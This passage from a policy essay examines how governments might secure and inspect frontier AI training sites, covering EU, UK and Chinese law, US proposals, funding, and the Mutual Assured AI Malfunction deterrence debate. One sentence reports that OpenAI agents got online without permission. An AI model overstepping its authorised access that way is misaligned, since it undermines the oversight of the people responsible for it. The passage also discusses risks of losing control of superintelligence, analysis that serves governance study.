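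The episode involved no inspector, warrant or visit to a data centre. It shows that a government can quickly stop people from using a model when it knows the model exists and who supplies it. This power is much less useful against a model the government doesn't know about. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that unpredictable orders could lead companies to keep more models in-house and share less with officials. If he is right, such orders could make secret training more common.

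Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to protect a training site. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. These duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

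A code of practice from July 2025 explains one way to comply. A developer that signs it must define which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers it should expect given what its models can do. The required security starts near RAND's SL3 and could go higher. Under the code, developers should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and encrypt the weights in storage and transit. They should admit only necessary staff to data centres and check regularly for intruders and unauthorised devices. They should also get outside experts to review their security.

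The code deals with theft better than SB 53 does. It requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt.

Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission can demand technical documents, which must include the amount of computing used and the length of training. It can also evaluate the model and request its source code. This gives it better access to training records than any American authority has. But its powers over these models, as adopted in 2024, include no express right to enter a data centre, and many of the sites are in the United States. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market,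 so it probably would not cover one that an American developer used only internally, outside Europe.

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general law on network security, lets national authorities inspect the sites of important data centre and cloud companies and order security audits. These companies must protect the physical surroundings of their systems as well as the software, and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The directive's category for data centre services excludes sites that a company owns and runs only for its own use. If a developer rents a hall in Europe, its landlord would therefore be supervised, but a developer that builds its own data centre may fall outside that category. Even at supervised sites, inspectors would be checking security and would have no particular reason to ask what the accelerators were training.

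### Britain and China

Britain made data centres part of its critical national infrastructure in September 2024. As in the American system, this gives operators more government support in an emergency but creates no security duties by itself. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, is meant to add them. As introduced, it would cover data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. Every frontier training site would easily exceed both limits, so Britain would avoid the gap in NIS2. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, report serious incidents within 24 hours and admit inspectors. Ministers would have to make further regulations before these duties applied. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government described Britain as still weighing such rules.

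China has more ways to examine how companies develop AI, at least on paper. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to explain the source, size and type of their training data, and how their algorithms work, when regulators ask. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But the measures don't apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so an internal training run can fall outside them, much as it can in Europe.

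In China, officials' power to enter data centres comes from older rules on network security. Rules that the Ministry of Public Security issued in 2018 let police enter the offices and machine rooms of internet companies, including those that provide data centre services, and copy documents relevant to the inspection. Regulations from 2021 add duties for operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as yearly security checks and background checks on staff in key positions. The government doesn't publish a list of the operators it has designated, so outsiders can't tell whether the regulations cover any AI training site. These rules define officials' powers but are poor evidence of how often officials visit AI sites or what they look for there. A state can also exempt its own secret projects.

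### Pending bills and talks with China

The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The Chip Security Act is much more likely to pass, but it covers the location of exported chips and not what they are used to train.

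The United States and China also discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After the first, in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if one side suspected the other of sabotaging a training run, but neither side would learn from it what the other was training.

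The second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, produced more public statements than agreed text. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China's account included a commitment to keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying both leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. None of these accounts mentions inspections of data centres or limits on training runs.

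## How much authority should the state have over these sites?

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend two models worldwide. Yet the American laws written for frontier AI give officials no right to enter the data centres where companies train such models. Some people would leave the security of these sites to the companies. Others want the state to help protect the sites, or to license or run the most sensitive projects. Some proposals would also have rival states inspect each other's sites under an agreement.

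### From voluntary standards to mutual inspection

The case for leaving companies in charge is that their engineers know where the weights are and which controls would cripple research. The SL5 draft is the most ambitious product of this approach. It is voluntary, and Thiergart and colleagues, who developed it with frontier developers, tried to be "sensitive to competitive pressures". In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer objects to state control more generally, writing that every technological revolution brings the claim that powerful technology "must be centrally managed, or potentially even owned by the government". People have cited jobs and wealth-sharing as well as security to support that claim, so powers granted to secure data centres could end up serving other aims.

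Supporters of a partnership think frontier developers "face nation-state threats that exceed what any single company can address alone", as Gekker and colleagues put it. The government would share secret intelligence about attackers, help to vet staff and perhaps supply guards, while the company would still run the site and decide what to train. Thiergart and colleagues also accept that some of this help may be necessary, so the two camps disagree fairly little.

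Belfield would require developers to submit a structured case, with evidence, that a large training run was acceptably safe before starting it, and would give the state the power to refuse permission. Companies that build and operate nuclear power plants already have to make "safety cases" of this kind. Eventually, the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training together with companies at heavily secured sites. Belfield thinks this could be "more legitimate" than projects run by big technology companies or by single states, as well as better protected, less threatening to other countries and harder to misuse.

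The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants full public ownership of AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant seizing the companies.

The argument for mutual inspection is that a country can guard its own sites perfectly and still be in danger from a training run abroad. Belfield proposes an international agency that would check whether countries enforce common rules, and only countries that passed could import advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share its benefits, to give states a reason to join. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to keep looking for cheating, and states to deter it by threatening to retaliate.

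### Who should pay?

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guesses that protection against the most capable states would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. He admits this isn't a well-calibrated estimate. If it is roughly right, a company that buys this protection has a third less to spend on chips and researchers than a rival that doesn't. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, calls this a "tragedy of the commons".

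As an invented example, suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion, and that $2 billion of extra security would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 10%. The security would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $500 million, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it. But it would reduce the expected loss to society as a whole by $5.5 billion, so the spending would still be worthwhile.

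Taxpayers could pay for security that companies can't justify commercially. Gekker and colleagues recommend this kind of public investment, and the experts they consulted ranked partnerships for this purpose sixth in importance. Three of these researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from some of the recommendations. RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

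Subsidies are harder to justify for companies that can raise huge sums themselves. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites a valuation of $852 billion for OpenAI and reports that the company offered the US government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion. President Trump has presented such stakes as a way to share AI's wealth with the public. The stakes could also repay taxpayers for protecting the sites, but the government would then profit from the growth of companies whose security it is supposed to judge.

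The alternative is to make every developer pay for its own protection. American nuclear plant owners pay for their own armed guards, and the regulator tests the guards with a mock attack at least every three years. Because every owner has to meet the rule, nobody gains by skimping. Defence contractors can usually recover their security costs through their prices, but their main customer is the government, which wants the secrets kept. Most of an AI developer's customers have no such interest. For ordinary security, it therefore seems fairer to have all companies pay to meet a common minimum standard. Public money makes more sense for defences against the most capable states, and for research that every developer could use, such as on tamper-proof modules.

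### Can only a state stop another state?

American nuclear rules require a plant's owner to be able to defeat a defined force of armed attackers, but leave defence against an enemy state to the government. The same division makes sense for data centres, because no company could have fought off an attack like Iran's on the Amazon sites.

The division between company and state responsibility is less clear for the theft of weights. A company can limit outgoing data on its own, which works against both spies and criminals. But it can't collect intelligence inside a foreign hacking unit or threaten that unit's government with consequences. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues gave the highest importance to a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which only a government can carry out.

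However, states have a poor record of protecting their own secrets. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property behind its F-35 fighter, according to Ladish, and China still stole many of the designs. The attackers started with less secure contractors and used them to reach others. A partnership that protected an AI developer but neglected its chip suppliers and cloud provider could fail in the same way.

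Ladish also describes how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's files on its personnel. Those files included the debts, relationships and foreign contacts that people disclose to get a security clearance. If the government vetted AI researchers as thoroughly, it would create a similar file on the people with access to the weights and what might be used against them. State help is probably necessary against a top-priority operation, but it brings new risks and doesn't guarantee success.

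### Secrecy and the scrutiny of safety

The more tightly a state guards a project, the fewer people can notice that its models are unsafe. Outside evaluators might need clearances that take months to get. Employees who speak publicly now risk losing their jobs, and they could face prison if the work became classified. These problems are worst if the government runs the project itself, because officials could then classify evidence of their own mistakes.

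The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics thought promoting the industry weakened the agency's safety regulation, and in 1974 Congress decided to split the agency. A government department that trained frontier models and also judged whether they were safe would have the same conflict of interest. Belfield's international agency might have it too, because it would both promote AI research and police it.

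Private control doesn't guarantee openness either. Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports, and OpenAI's leaders missed early signs that the company's agents had got online without permission. A state inspector with a security clearance might see more than the public does now.

How much secrecy interferes with safety oversight depends on what is secret. A developer can publish what a model can do and how it misbehaved in tests without revealing its weights or the layout of the building. The conflict is harder to avoid when evaluators need to understand a new training method, because the method may be worth stealing. Governments could reduce the conflict by keeping the body that assesses safety separate from any body that guards the site or uses the model, and by letting the safety body publish its conclusions.

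### One government with the strongest models

A government that controlled the strongest models could use them to watch its citizens, outmanoeuvre the opposition or replace officials who might refuse an improper order. Company executives could abuse the same power, and voters can't remove them. Ackerman wants to take that power away from executives, but he objects that the industry is "embedding itself within the Security State". Nationalisation could strengthen the security state unless courts and legislators kept real control over it.

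Belfield proposes involving several allied countries as well as companies, so that no single government decides everything. This would make abuse by one leader harder, but it would do much less to reassure countries outside the alliance.

Those countries have reasons to worry even if the leading state behaves well at home. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the word "trampling" for the possibility that a state would use a decisive advantage in AI to undermine another country's survival. Foreign governments may fear this without being sure that such an advantage is technically possible.

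### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this fear could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. Their argument runs as follows:

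1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could overpower its rivals and perhaps even make their nuclear weapons useless. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rivals can't rely on promises of good behaviour, so they will see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They are able to watch the project and disable it, because frontier training needs huge sites that nobody can quickly protect from a determined state.
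4. They will therefore act before the project succeeds.
5. Each state can foresee this, so none will dare to try for sole control.

If this is right, a secret national crash programme is a bad idea because it invites the sabotage it most needs to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject leaving AI companies entirely alone. They don't trust a voluntary halt either, because wary states would be unlikely to accept one without a way to detect and stop violations.

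They recommend that governments discuss which projects they would not tolerate, begin with mild responses that leave room to back down, and open their sites to some inspection, rather than simply wait and strike.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly accurate. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it finishes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why the difference matters. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

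(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the cost of striking, D is the damage if the strike fails, and π is the chance that it destroys the rival's ability to retaliate. If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must exceed 102 when π is 50%, but 10,000 when π is 1%. A state that can reliably retaliate is therefore fairly safe if it waits. In a race to human-level AI, the model assumes that the loser ends up with almost nothing and also suffers if the winner loses control. Waiting is then no longer safe, and the threat of later retaliation doesn't help. MAIM tries to replace that missing threat with an earlier one.

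### Objections and replies

Wildeford and Delaney dispute the first premise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that AI may advance gradually enough for no country to get far ahead, and that rivals could protect their nuclear forces. A defender of MAIM who commented on their article replied that a lead should be measured in ability rather than time, because a few months' lead could become an enormous gap in ability if automated research speeds up progress. Much of the rest of the debate depends on this disagreement about how AI will develop.

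Another problem is deciding when to act. A developer can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems to justify sabotage, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis adds that a general improvement in programming also helps with AI research, so a state can hardly ban progress in AI research while allowing progress in programming. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, since most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence.

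They also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But everyone would recognise the collapse of a power grid, whereas governments may not agree on when AI research has become fully automated, particularly if people still approve some of the results.

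Even a clear red line is useless if rivals can't see who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and buildings reveal little about improvements in algorithms, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state may therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project.

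False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency flags 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so about two in three alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want inspections to improve visibility. Abecassis finds this circular because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win access for inspectors, but the threat isn't credible without visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can start with the ordinary espionage they already carry out. That partly resolves the circularity, but states would have to make early decisions with the worst information.

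Escalation is the most serious danger. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore fear American dominance in AI less than the consequences of trying to prevent it, and its threat to intervene would lose credibility. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr quotes an earlier critique he wrote with two RAND colleagues, which warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

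Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself an aggressive act, and that early, limited responses give both sides time to back down. They may be right that the danger exists anyway, but an official who has publicly promised to stop a project will find it harder to wait for better evidence.

Finally, a state could spread its training over many sites or rebuild what it lost. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could disable hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons. Abecassis reports that in the simulation games he had seen, sabotage slowed both countries but stopped neither. If the prize is world domination, a delay may not deter anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a delay is useful and that protecting a project against sabotage takes money from research. They add that a state which hardens its sites while refusing to talk or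 allow inspection has shown its hostile intentions.

### Better guarded sites and more suspicious rivals

That last reply creates a difficulty for everyone who wants better security. A company may build thick walls and isolate its network only to keep thieves out, but a rival country may think it is preparing a bid for dominance. Theft can even calm a rival, because a country with a copy of the best model has less reason to fear falling behind. The commenter who defended MAIM similarly argued that stealing weights reduces the gap between states. If better security stops the theft, the rival loses both the copy and much of its view into the project.

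| | Rivals can't check what the site does | Rivals can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak security** | Theft is easy, and spying gives rivals some idea of progress | Rivals have less to fear, but thieves can still take the weights |
| **Strong security** | Theft is hard, and rivals have to guess what they are missing | Theft is hard, and rivals know more about what the site is doing |

Greater state involvement can make foreign governments more suspicious of a site. A foreign government may regard a company's site as an ordinary business, but soldiers at the gate and intelligence officers in the building would make it look like a military project. A nationalised project would look even more like one. Governments that want to help companies with security should therefore explain early what the help is for, though an explanation alone won't convince a worried rival.

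Some strategists would accept the suspicion and try to make attacks pointless instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and to disperse and harden their sites in case either breaks the promise. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a related idea from 2022, in which states threaten to retaliate against attacks on essential AI infrastructure. These proposals would all protect sites that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep vulnerable.

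The choice between these strategies depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence might arrive. If progress is gradual and uneven, as Mazarr expects, strong site security removes a temptation to attack without giving anyone a decisive lead. If progress is sudden, the same security could protect a project until its rivals can no longer respond. Inspection would help in both cases because it could reassure rivals about a harmless project or warn them about a dangerous one. Abecassis would make inspection easier by setting limits much earlier, on advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily than automated research. These limits would also delay some of AI's benefits.

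Companies are already strengthening their defences, but the inspection methods that rival states could trust are mostly still proposals. Without a deliberate effort to develop those methods, rivals probably won't be able to inspect the first highly secure sites. A developer planning such a site could at least leave room for inspectors' equipment at its few network exits, which would cost far less during construction than afterwards.
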